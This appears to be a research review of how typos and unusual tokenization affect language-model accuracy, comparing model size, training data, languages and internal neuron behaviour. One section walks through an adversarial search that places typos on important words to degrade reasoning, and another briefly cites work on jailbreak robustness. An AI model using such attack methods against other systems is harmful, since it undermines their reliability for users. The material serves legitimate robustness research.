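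Which of the two kinds of typo does more harm also depends on the task. Swaps did almost twice as much harm as wrong keys in maths but slightly less in BoolQ. This fits the earlier finding that a swap in a number usually makes the answer wrong.

Heavier noise widened the gap between maths and the other tasks. When the share of damaged words rose from 5% to 30%, the average GSM8K score fell from 61.9% to 19.1% with wrong keys and from 54.9% to 11.2% with swaps. BoolQ scores fell much less.

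Larger models lose less accuracy under this noise, but they still lose some. Swaps lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by 13 points, about half the average loss of the four small models, while its accuracy on BoolQ was stable.

The size of these losses is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues' results for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, vary widely between experiments. In the main test, wrong keys in 10% of the words lowered its GSM8K score from 69.8% to 51.8%. In a second experiment, with 500 problems and the same noise rate, the score fell only from 69.4% to 64.2%, and swaps lowered it by 1.2 points, compared with 27.8 in the main test. In a third, with 100 problems, the score fell from 80% to 42%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, so something besides the noise rate probably changed between the experiments, perhaps the prompt or how the typos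 affected numbers.

In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of maths problems and measured how often noise turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened most often on MATH, a set of competition problems, and least often on MultiArith, a set of short arithmetic problems that the models solved almost perfectly.

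Harder problems therefore seem more sensitive to noise, but the measure exaggerates this. The models sampled their answers at random, so a model that solves a problem only some of the time can get it right on the first try and wrong on the second, even when the text stays clean. MATH has many such problems and MultiArith has few.

Logical inference was the least stable of the three tasks in the study by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, but among the most stable of the five in MulTypo. A task's rank depends on which other tasks are compared, how long the texts are, and how far the score on clean text is above chance. In general, typos seem to do the most harm when a single damaged word carries information that appears nowhere else in the text, most clearly with numbers in a maths problem.

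### Typos placed on the important words

Ordinary typos land anywhere, and many hit words that the question could do without. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, instead searched for the places where a typo would do most harm, much as Pruthi and colleagues had done with BERT. Their method works in four steps:

1. It calculates which words in the question most affect the probability that the model will reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." The researchers chose this reply as a stand-in for failure because it suits any question.
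2. It picks one of these words and one of its letters at random, then applies a common typing error: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. It does this many times to produce a batch of candidates.
3. It runs the model on every candidate and keeps the one that makes the refusal most likely.
4. It repeats the process until the question has the chosen number of edits, which was one, two, four or eight.

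The calculation in the first step needs the model's parameters, so for larger and closed models Gan and colleagues reused the typos that the search found for Mistral 7B. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Typos found on | Clean | Four random typos | Four targeted typos | Eight targeted typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.5 | the same model | 15.1% | – | 7.1% | 4.6% |
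| Mistral 7B | 7.2 | the same model | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 8.5 | the same model | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | Mistral 7B | 33.4% | – | 26.2% | 24.3% |
| Vicuna 33B | 33 | Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | Mistral 7B | 68.5% | – | 57.9% | 53.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | not published | Mistral 7B | 72% | – | 62% | 58% |

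The placement of typos mattered more than their number. Four random typos, which damage roughly a tenth of the words in a typical GSM8K problem, lowered Vicuna 33B's accuracy by less than a point and did not lower Gemma 7B's. Four targeted typos lowered accuracy by 11.8 points for Vicuna 33B and 10.1 points for Gemma 7B.

The effect of size is mixed. Eight targeted typos removed 70% of Gemma 2B's score and 42% of Gemma 7B's, but 27% of Vicuna 13B's and 41% of Vicuna 33B's. ChatGPT and Mixtral lost the smallest shares, about a fifth, but the comparison favors them because the small models faced typos that the search had tailored to each of them, while the larger models faced typos tailored to Mistral 7B. A search run directly on the larger models would probably have found more damaging typos.

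These models are old, and their clean scores are far below those of current models. Alavi and colleagues gave the same ready-made typos to newer models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Accuracy was usually close to the clean score, and the typos hurt only slightly more than punctuation marks inserted at random in the lightest setting. The typos carried over poorly to the newer models, although a new search on those models might still find harmful typos.

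Real misspellings from the Wikipedia list did more damage than the targeted typos in the same tests, lowering average accuracy by about 8%. This drop remained when a model answered each problem up to 25 times and Alavi and colleagues took the most common answer. Voting raised accuracy on both clean and noisy problems, but it cannot correct a word that the model misreads the same way every time. The Wikipedia misspellings may do more damage partly because there are more of them, since the targeted set has at most eight edits per question and the Wikipedia list may replace many more words.

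Research on other deliberate attacks, such as prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, also gives little reason to rely on size. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) found "little to no benefit" from larger models without explicit defences. A revised version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), more cautiously concludes that larger models are not consistently more robust without safety training.

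### Questions about the letters themselves

Tolerating typos usually means working out the intended word and ignoring the mistake. But some requests depend on the mistake, such as counting the letters in a word exactly as typed. Leading models still got such questions wrong in late 2025.

The best-known example is counting the Rs in "strawberry", which chatbots long answered with two. On 16 November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that the most advanced models answered this question correctly, but that small changes could still make them fail. Gemini gave a wrong answer when the researchers added an extra R to "strawberry" and put a bracket beside it. Made-up and misspelled words also led to wrong answers, as did variations on the question put to ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5.

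These are screenshots of a few attempts that the researchers picked because the models failed, so they show that the failure exists but not how often it happens. All three companies have since released newer models. In January 2026, the researchers also collected evidence that developers had trained recent models specifically on the strawberry question. If so, a correct answer to it would be weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

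Correcting for typos may even cause some of these errors. A model that treats "strawberrry" as "strawberry" gets the intended word right, but it will count three Rs instead of four. Though nobody has shown that this happened in the screenshots, it would explain why a model can handle a misspelled question and still fail when the question is about the misspelling.

Small open models count letters badly even when words are spelled correctly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same count, usually one, for most words, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

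Tokens probably cause part of the difficulty, because they hide a word's letters from the model. Rabe and colleagues tested this by training two models with about 900 million parameters each on the same text, giving only one of them information about the letters in each token. On their test of 5,000 questions, the model with this information counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the standard model, and named the letter at a given position correctly 16.2% of the time, compared with 10.3%. Neither model could spell a single word backwards, and both usually printed it forwards instead.

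## Is it the parameters or the training data that helps?

Extra parameters seem to help even when the training text stays the same. Altıntaş and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on the same text, and with noise, the largest lost about half as large a share of its score as the smallest did. The evidence that more training data helps is weaker. Training one model on 62% more text made no clear difference, and comparisons involving much larger amounts of text also change other things.

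### Why the two are hard to separate

Larger models have usually been trained on more text, including more misspellings, so either their size or their training data could be why they lose less accuracy to typos. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), larger models stayed more accurate than smaller ones as the researchers put typos into up to 16 tokens. The test used only questions that each model had answered correctly without typos, which removes differences in accuracy on clean text but not differences in training data.

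According to the data explanation, a model tolerates a misspelling because it has often seen that misspelling where the correct word belongs. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of English, and writers misspell it in one particular way once in every thousand uses. A hundred billion tokens, or about 75 billion words, would contain that misspelling about 75 times, while five billion tokens would contain it about four times. If this explanation is right, a model of fixed size should tolerate typos better the more text it reads, and adding parameters without adding text should help little. Models should also do best on common misspellings and in languages with plenty of text.

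The parameter explanation is that a larger model learns more from the same text. It can store rarer spellings, or infer a word from its pieces and the rest of the sentence. If so, when models are trained on identical text, typos should reduce the larger ones' performance less, even typos too odd to have appeared in that text.

Both explanations may be partly right, since a small model could encounter a misspelling 75 times in training and still not learn it. The finding that random typos do more harm than human-like ones fits the data explanation, but Zhao and colleagues did not count the typos in any training text.

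### Text and size in the nine-model study

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues thought training data was the main reason the mT5 models did best in their tests. They compared how many training tokens each model had in each language. The table shows their English token counts beside the English results on logical inference, where Wikipedia typos damaged 14% of tokens.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | English text (billions of tokens) | Clean | Noisy | Absolute loss (points) | Relative loss |
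|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.18 | 4.6 | 82.6% | 71.9% | 10.6 | 12.9% |
| XLM-R | 0.28 | roughly 65 | 84.8% | 75.2% | 9.6 | 11.3% |
| BLOOM-7B | 7 | 112 | 89.5% | 82.5% | 7.1 | 7.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 7 | 750 | 90.7% | 84.6% | 6.1 | 6.7% |
| mT5-300M | 0.3 | 2,733 | 73.9% | 65.8% | 8.1 | 10.9% |
| mT5-580M | 0.58 | 2,733 | 84.5% | 74.3% | 10.2 | 12.1% |
| mT5-1B | 1.2 | 2,733 | 88.8% | 80.4% | 8.4 | 9.5% |
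| mT5-3B | 3.7 | 2,733 | 90.1% | 83.1% | 7.0 | 7.8% |
| mT5-13B | 13 | 2,733 | 91.3% | 86.0% | 5.3 | 5.8% |

The study gives no unit for its token counts, but BLOOM's figure is consistent with billions. XLM-R's figure of 0.30 is probably in terabytes, since it matches the size of the English portion of the model's 2.5-terabyte training collection. At four to five bytes per token, that would be roughly 65 billion tokens.

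If we include only the largest mT5, models with more English training text always have smaller losses. They are also larger, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of data and size. The mT5 models share their training text but differ in size, and their loss in English roughly halves from 580 million to 13 billion parameters. The two largest models had different fine-tuning settings, but training data cannot explain the improvement. The 580-million-parameter mT5 also lost about as much as mBERT and XLM-R, although its text came from a far larger collection.

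Falcon and BLOOM were trained on more text than the two encoders but lost more performance on average. However, their poor averages come from name-finding, and both lost less than either encoder in English inference, so they are not strong evidence against the idea that more training data helps.

Falcon and BLOOM also allow a rough test of the effect of training data, because both have 7 billion parameters and a similar design but were trained on different mixtures of languages. Falcon had nearly seven times as much English text and lost one point less in English. BLOOM had more than twice as much Spanish text (40 billion tokens against 17 billion) and lost 5.2 points in Spanish (86.6% to 81.4%), while Falcon lost 5.9 (86.3% to 80.4%). BLOOM also had almost three times as much French text, but both models lost 4.7 or 4.8 points in French. The English and Spanish results therefore fit the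 explanation that more training data helps, but with 5,010 questions per language, gaps of a point or less could be chance.

The counts may also exaggerate how much text the mT5 models read. Their training collection contains six times as much English as Spanish, but the same study lists English as 5.67% of mT5's training mixture and Spanish as 3.09%, a ratio of less than two. The developers seem to have trained the models on a more even mix of languages than the collection contains.

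### Do languages with more text lose less?

If training data matters, models should tolerate typos best in the languages they were trained on most. Zhao and colleagues compared eight languages, using MulTypo to add typos to 10% of the words. Each cell below gives the average clean score, the noisy score and, in brackets, the relative loss. A negative loss means the score rose.

| Language | Script | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
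|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 56.4 → 57.5 (−2.0%) | 62.3 → 58.8 (5.6%) | 57.5 → 55.8 (3.0%) |
| German | Latin | 53.0 → 52.2 (1.5%) | 52.9 → 50.8 (4.0%) | 40.9 → 38.3 (6.4%) |
| French | Latin | 53.6 → 52.1 (2.8%) | 54.8 → 53.0 (3.3%) | 46.3 → 43.4 (6.3%) |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 57.3 → 50.5 (11.9%) | 55.0 → 52.4 (4.7%) | 41.9 → 35.3 (15.8%) |
| Greek | Greek | 55.3 → 55.4 (−0.2%) | 47.6 → 44.5 (6.5%) | 39.1 → 37.1 (5.1%) |
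| Arabic | Arabic | 51.3 → 46.3 (9.7%) | 47.2 → 44.6 (5.5%) | 30.6 → 28.5 (6.9%) |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 45.6 → 41.3 (9.4%) | 41.0 → 36.9 (10.0%) | 26.9 → 24.6 (8.6%) |
| Bengali | Bengali | 47.3 → 42.3 (10.6%) | 38.3 → 31.6 (17.5%) | 20.3 → 19.1 (5.9%) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages with both plentiful data and a familiar script, such as the Latin alphabet. They write that English has some of the smallest losses in all three model families. That holds for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost a smaller share of its score in German, French and Russian than in English. Gemma's gain in English is probably due to chance, which suggests that differences of a point or two between languages mean little.

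Gemma lost nothing in Greek, which has its own alphabet. This seems to count against the script explanation, but the Greek average leaves out the maths test, one of the tasks that typos hurt most, because that test has no Greek version. The fairest comparison is between German, French, Arabic and Hindi, which appear in all five tasks. In every model family, German and French lost a smaller share than Arabic and Hindi. German and French have both the Latin script and more training text, so this result fits either explanation.

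Russian is the best test of whether script or the amount of training text matters, because it has plenty of text but uses Cyrillic. Gemma and OLMo lost a lot of accuracy in Russian, which suggests that script matters, but Qwen lost less in Russian than in English. On the AIME competition problems, which are the same in every language, Qwen's accuracy fell more in Russian, and especially Bengali, than in English, German or French. With only 60 problems per language, this is weak support for the script explanation. The study doesn't include the opposite case, a language with Latin script and little training text.

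Translation gives a similar result. Typos in the source text did less harm when Gemma translated from English than when it translated into English. English is probably the most common language in its training data.

In the study by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, however, almost every model lost more points in English than in the other languages. The largest mT5 fell from 91.3% to 86.0% on English inference and from 85.3% to 81.8% on Turkish, although typos damaged 14% of tokens in English and 15% in Turkish. The mT5 collection contains 38 times as much English as Turkish, and English made up about three times as much of the training mixture. The Wikipedia typos may have been more harmful in English, where they often fell on verbs. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues also found that the correlation between the amount of text in a language and the loss from typos varied from task to task.

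Altıntaş and colleagues controlled the amount of training text. Each of their fourteen models has about a billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were English and 15 billion each were Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers prepared the altered questions. The table shows the average effect of keyboard errors on these models. The noisy scores are approximate, because they were calculated by applying the average relative loss to the average clean score.

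| Language | Training text (billions of tokens) | Clean | Noisy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| Italian | 15 | 81% | 66% | 18% |
| Chinese | 15 | 92% | 75% | 19% |
| Turkish | 15 | 76% | 58% | 24% |
| Farsi | 15 | 78% | 58% | 26% |

Italian lost the same share as English with less than half the training text. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet but lost nearly as much as Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, so neither the amount of text nor the script predicts which languages lose most. Altıntaş and colleagues think noise is especially harmful in languages like Turkish, which build long words from many parts, because a small error can make the tokenizer split the whole word differently. But the order changed with a separate set of typos that included swapped letters, where Italian lost 23% and Turkish 17%. Each language has only 40 basic questions,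 so one or two of them can change these figures noticeably.

### Three sizes trained on the same text

The most direct test of parameter count comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters in the same way, all with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. They tested the models on several kinds of noise, including keyboard errors, missing letters, missing spaces and text-scanning errors. The noisy scores in the table are again approximate.

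| Parameters (billions) | English, clean | English, noisy | Relative loss | Other four languages, clean | Other four, noisy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93% | 74% | 20% | 73% | 54% | 26% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 15% | 85% | 65% | 24% |
| 7 | 100% | 91% | 9% | 90% | 77% | 14% |

The relative loss falls with model size in English and in the other languages. In English, the absolute loss also falls, from about 19 points to 9, so the largest model's advantage does not come only from a higher score on clean text. In the other languages, the absolute loss barely changes between the two smaller models, then drops from about 20 points to 13 in the largest.

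The English result is less certain than it looks. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model three times from different random starting values, and its English losses were 9%, 9% and 14%. One of these three is the model in the table, and its loss is listed as 15% elsewhere in the paper. The 7-billion-parameter model's 9% loss is therefore within the smaller model's range. In the other languages, the three runs lost between 24% and 29%, well above the largest model's 14%, so the improvement there is more likely to be real.

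Altıntaş and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size. They base this on an average over all their changes to the text, which include decorative Unicode letters, accents and scientific notation as well as typos. The three models lost 26%, 26% and 22% on that average. They acknowledge that noise is an exception, and their own results for spelling noise suggest that size matters more. Outside English, the fourteen 1-billion-parameter models lost between 18% and 25% to noise, depending on the tokenizer. The 7-billion-parameter model lost less than any of them, even though its tokenizer was one of the weaker ones at the smaller size.

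### More text at the same size

To check whether the amount of text matters, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of their models on an identical set of documents. The Comma tokenizer cuts text into shorter pieces than Llama's, so its model needed 161,938 training steps instead of the usual 100,000 to get through them, and read 62% more text than in its first run.

The extra text did not appear to help with noise. In English, the model's clean score rose from 95% to 97%, but its noisy score stayed at about 84% or 85%, so its relative loss rose from 11% to 13%. That increase is too small to show that more text does harm. In the other languages, the relative loss was 20% both times.

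This tests the effect of data much less strongly than the three-size experiment tests the effect of parameters, because the amount of text grew by less than two-thirds while the number of parameters grew 23-fold. The training text also came from web pages filtered for quality, which probably contain fewer misspellings than ordinary ones, so adding more of it may not have exposed the model to many new typos.

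Developers' own models offer a bigger contrast in training text. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size and design as the research model with the Llama tokenizer, but it was trained for far longer. In English, noise lowered the Meta model's score from 97% to about 89%, a relative loss of 8%, compared with 15% for the research model. But two of the three research runs lost 9%, so the true advantage may be close to zero. In the other languages, Meta's model lost 18% and the research model 24%. Meta's model had a much lower clean score in those languages, 63% against 85%, and after correction for guessing, the losses are about 30% for Meta's model and 34% for the research model. This small gap could come from differences in the kind of text or the training method.

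The tokenizer can affect noise tolerance more than a large difference in the amount of training text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on the same number of tokens, which came to about 471 gigabytes of text for the Gemma 2 tokenizer but only about 100 for a tokenizer that reads single bytes. Outside English, the byte-level model still lost less to noise, 18% against 25% for the model with the Gemma 2 tokenizer. Its average score on clean text was lower, 78% against 83%, but not by enough to explain the difference.

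### Training on typos and on unusual splits

Training on misspelled text tests the data explanation more directly than adding ordinary text does, and it has helped some older models. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2018 finding by Heigold and colleagues that training on noisy data reduced the harm noise did to neural networks. Cooper Stickland and colleagues' XLM-R also lost much less performance to noise after extra training on Wikipedia edits and artificial noise, with no added parameters. But fine-tuning on misspelled reviews hardly helped BERT against the worst-case typos used by Pruthi and colleagues.

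Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM on noisy text for name-finding. In French, the gap between clean and noisy scores narrowed partly because the model did worse on clean text, as it had in English. The French score rose from 53.1 to 54.7 on noisy text but fell from 62.2 to 60.0 on clean text.

A model can also learn to cope with unusual tokens without seeing any typos. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with small pieces, such as single characters, and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of these merges during training, so the model sees the same word split in different ways. A typo also makes the tokenizer split a word into unusual pieces, so training with BPE-dropout might prepare the model for typos.

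Chai and colleagues tested BPE-dropout on Mistral 7B. They trained it further with five passes over 111,000 artificial examples, skipping between 0% and 80% of the merges. Then they tested it on seven tasks about the letters in words, such as counting a letter, naming the letter at a given position, and finding the longest string that two words share. Skipping 20% of merges often gave better results than skipping none. Skipping 60% or 80% usually gave worse results, perhaps because the model needed more training to adjust to so much variation.

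These tasks differ from answering misspelled questions, and the artificial examples were designed for the same kinds of task. The experiment shows that a change in training can improve a model's knowledge of letters without increasing its size. Chai and colleagues did not test the retrained model on typos, so whether the change also helps with them is still an open question.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) provides similar evidence by comparing OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models at different stages of training. When text without typos was split into single-character tokens, the base models failed to write coherent answers. Versions with the same number of parameters that were trained further on example requests and answers did much better. Because the test changed only how the text was split, it is evidence about split words rather than missing or wrong letters.

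### An experiment that could separate them

To settle the question, researchers could train one model design at several sizes, with several amounts of the same text for each size, and then test every model on common misspellings and on random typos that never occur in the training text. If exposure is what matters, more text should help mainly with the common misspellings, and at every size. If parameters matter in their own right, larger models should also do better on the random typos.

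The amount of text and the number of typos in it are also different factors. To separate them, researchers could train one model on ordinary web text and another on a copy with the spelling corrected. If the second model handled typos just as well, exposure to misspellings would not explain why models tolerate typos.

The first experiment may not need any new training. EleutherAI's Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI has also released copies of each model saved at many points in training. Testing these copies on typos would show how tolerance changes with model size and with the amount of training text. The Allen Institute for AI has released similar copies of its OLMo models, but Zhao and colleagues tested only the fully trained versions.

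None of the typo studies above ran this test or counted the misspellings in a model's training text. The experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues come closest, comparing three model sizes trained on the same amount of text and two amounts of text at one model size. Pythia's training text is mostly English, so testing its models could separate the effects of size and data in English but would do little to explain why typos hurt performance more in some languages than in others.

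## How does a model recover the intended word, and what does size change?

A typo creates two problems for a model. The tokenizer splits the misspelled word into unfamiliar tokens, and some of the letters are wrong or missing. Researchers can test the first problem alone by giving a model correctly spelled text split into unusual tokens. Models with about 4 billion parameters already handle this well in English, but wrong letters remain hard for much larger models. It is less clear how a model works out the intended word, because most studies of models' inner workings identify the parts that respond to a typo without showing which parts repair it.

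### Correct letters in unfamiliar tokens

Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3 models clean maths problems split into one token per character. The 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 34.9 points and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 2.6. Only the tokens changed, so the unusual split caused these losses.

A milder version of the test split each word once at a random place, so that "apple" might become "app" and "le", and tokenized each part as usual. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 93.6% to 93.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. These drops are about eight and five questions out of 1,319, small enough to be due to chance.

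When the models answered problems split into single-character tokens, they did not mention the strange tokens or reassemble the words before solving them, so any repair happened inside the model. To make such a repair, a model needs to know which letters make up a word, although a token does not show them. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) found that Gemma 2 9B could correctly spell out 97.4% of 814 English words that are single tokens. Yet the same model struggled to judge whether a given letter appears in a word, so it cannot use its knowledge of spelling equally well for every task.

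Tokens do more harm when they mix real letters with noise. Zhuo and colleagues inserted a capital "A" after every character, and accuracy dropped to 3.2%, lower than with two As after each character. The tokenizer often merged a single "A" with a neighbouring letter, and this gap disappeared when they forced every character into its own token. The text was the same, so the merged tokens caused the extra errors. Ordinary typos can also produce misleading tokens, such as the "nat" in "natuee".

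Models learn to handle split words at a much smaller size than scrambled ones. When words were split into single-character tokens, Qwen3 lost 59% of its score at 0.6 billion parameters but only 5% at 4 billion. When every word was scrambled, it lost 99% and 92% at those sizes, and still lost 35% at 32 billion. Scrambling also produces unfamiliar tokens, but these can explain only a small part of the 4-billion-parameter model's loss. Putting letters back in order seems to need a much larger model than joining letters that are already in order.

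### Unusual splits in 27 languages

English may make the first problem look easier than it is. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. For each prompt, they picked a split at random from all the ways to divide the text into tokens in the model's vocabulary. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

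The table shows their results for three sizes of Qwen3. The absolute losses are approximate because they come from multiplying the average clean score by the average relative loss.

| Benchmark | Parameters (billions) | Usual tokens | Relative loss | Absolute loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths problems) | 4 | 44.3 | 21.1% | 9.3 |
| | 8 | 45.9 | 19.9% | 9.2 |
| | 14 | 45.3 | 16.2% | 7.3 |
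| MLQA (questions about a passage) | 4 | 47.6 | 14.6% | 7.0 |
| | 8 | 58.1 | 12.0% | 7.0 |
| | 14 | 65.3 | 10.8% | 7.1 |

On the maths problems, the three models scored about the same with the usual tokens, so the largest model's smaller relative loss shows greater tolerance. On the passage questions, all three lost about 7 points, and the relative loss fell only because the larger models started from higher scores. Ghosh and Jyothi also ran two multiple-choice tests, but the 4-billion-parameter model often failed to follow the instructions, and its score rose when the tokens were unusual. The relative loss on those tests was a little over one point smaller for the 14-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion-parameter model.

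Model family made a larger difference than size. Across six benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8% of its score, about twice the 11.4% that Qwen3 8B lost. More than tripling the size of Qwen cut its loss by about a quarter on each benchmark in the table.

Unusual splits tend to contain more tokens than the normal one, so the extra length might have caused the loss. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this by using only splits within 5% of the normal length. Most of the loss remained, which suggests that where the tokenizer cuts a word matters in itself.

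They left out languages such as Bengali and Tamil because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. In the MulTypo results, Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali, more than in any other language. Since a typo can hardly split a Bengali word further, most of that loss probably comes from wrong letters or weaker knowledge of the language.

Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned a model on 1,116 English questions, each repeated in 30 different splits. Its average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with the usual tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random splits. The relative loss barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%, although they present the method as a way to reduce sensitivity to tokenization. Training on 30 identical copies of each question gave 81.2% and 73.7%, so most of the improvement came from the extra training and only about one point from varying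 the splits.

### What the surrounding words can settle

When a word's letters are out of order, they may match more than one real word. Sperduti and Moreo measured how often this happens in the British National Corpus, a collection of British English with 1,094,782 different words. Only 1,372 of these, about 0.1%, have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters as another word, as "except" and "expect" do. If the first and last letters can move too, 13,904 words, or 1.3%, can be rearranged into another word, including "who" and "how".

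Some of these words are very common, so the question still comes up often. The looser rule produced 36.2 million test sentences. BERT picked the right word from context in 97.0% of them, about the same as the 96.6% it scored when the first and last letters stayed in place.

Clean context is therefore usually enough to identify a word, but this doesn't show that models rely on it. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which large language models relied more on a scrambled word's form than on its context.

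They also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on clean and scrambled Wikipedia text. Scrambling lowered performance less than they expected. But they put each word's inner letters in alphabetical order, so "embedding" always became "ebddeimng", which a model can learn as a new spelling. Real typos vary, so they are harder to learn.

### How far a typo's effect spreads inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, which the next layer uses as input. Researchers can compare the hidden states for clean and misspelled text to see how much a typo changes them.

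In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from different points in its training. They gave each copy programming tasks split into unusual tokens and, separately, tasks with typos, and measured how far the hidden state of the last token moved. As training went on, the shift shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The last layer differs from the one before it only by a step that rescales the numbers, so the growth there may have little to do with the meaning of the text.

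The model kept the same number of parameters throughout, so training alone made its hidden states less sensitive to both kinds of change. This fits the idea that exposure to more text helps. But the study doesn't show that smaller shifts led to better answers to misspelled questions, only that the two were correlated.

The change in hidden states is also concentrated near the typo. *Latent Undertow* (2026) measured the angle between the hidden states for clean and misspelled text. About ten tokens after the typo, the angle was less than 15% of its size at the typo. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a small Gemma 4 model. In Llama, a neighbouring-key typo ten tokens before the end of a message turned the final hidden state by 4.7 degrees, compared with 34.6 degrees between two different messages.

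A typo can change the answer even when the angle is small, because a wrong number may barely alter the model's overall state. The three models are also too close in size to show whether larger models limit the damage better.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen 2.5 models on Wikipedia text. In the smallest GPT-2, typos and random character replacements changed hidden states more than any of the four other changes they tried, including shuffled tokens and synonyms. Two things exaggerate this difference. The typos and character replacements damaged 5% of characters, which works out to about 23% of five-letter words, while the other changes affected only 5% of words or tokens. Typos also change the number of tokens, so the comparison often pairs hidden states from different words, a problem the researchers point out.

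The same study used a stronger method, activation patching. The researchers ran GPT-2 on damaged text, replaced the output of one attention head (a part of a layer that carries information from one token to another) with its output on the clean text, and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. If the behaviour recovers, the head's output must have contributed to the failure.

Chan and colleagues found that patching heads that tend to copy earlier tokens led to more recovery than patching other heads. The correlation between a head's copying score and the recovery was 0.74 when tokens had been replaced at random and 0.60 when they had been shuffled. The effect of each patch is causal, but the link with copying is a correlation across 144 heads, which they say does not establish copying as the mechanism. They did not patch any text with typos, because patching needs the clean and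 damaged texts to have matching tokens.

Their results also show no clear trend with size. With typos in 5% of characters, GPT-2's ability to predict the next token dropped slightly more than Qwen's, relative to clean text, but at 30% it dropped less. These figures are averages over all sizes in each family, and the two families use different tokenizers.

A typo might put a model in an unusual state, or simply in the state it has when it doesn't know the answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing this by comparing the hidden states for misspelled questions with those for clean questions that the model gets wrong. If the two groups look alike, the typo has only made the question harder. The study runs this comparison at the layer where clean and misspelled questions differ most, so some separation between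 clean and misspelled questions is built in. The comparison describes the state a typo produces but can't show that this state causes the error.

### Neurons that respond to typos

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) went further by switching off parts of the model. After the attention heads in each layer, another part processes every token separately, and the individual values inside it are called neurons. Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to wrong letters as opposed to unfamiliar tokens. Their method has four steps:

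1. They gave each model dictionary definitions and asked for the word. For "a young swan", the answer is "cygnet". From 62,643 definitions, they kept the 5,000 for which the model was most confident of the right answer, or 1,000 for the Llama models.
2. They made two altered copies of each definition. One had a random letter or digit inserted into an important word, so that "young" became "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". The other kept the correct letters but used the same number of tokens, for example "y" and "oung".
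3. They measured each neuron's average activation, or strength of response, at the altered word and just before the answer.
4. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was with the typo than with either of the other versions, and called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

With *A* for average activation, the score is

score = *A*(typo) − max(*A*(clean), *A*(split))

Subtracting the larger of the two comparison values filters out neurons that respond only to an unusual split. The study is therefore one of the few to separate the two problems inside a model.

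To test whether the typo neurons matter, the researchers set those neurons' output to zero and ran the model again. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the share of words each model named correctly. With all neurons on, every model scored 100% on clean definitions because the researchers had picked only definitions that model could answer.

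| Model | Parameters (billions) | Typo, all neurons on | Typo, random neurons off | Typo, typo neurons off | Clean, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 86% | 87% | 73% | 84% |
| | 9 | 93% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| | 27 | 95% | 94% | 91% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 69% | 61% | 46% | 73% |
| | 3 | 90% | 89% | 79% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 94% | 93% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 92% | 91% | 71% | 84% |
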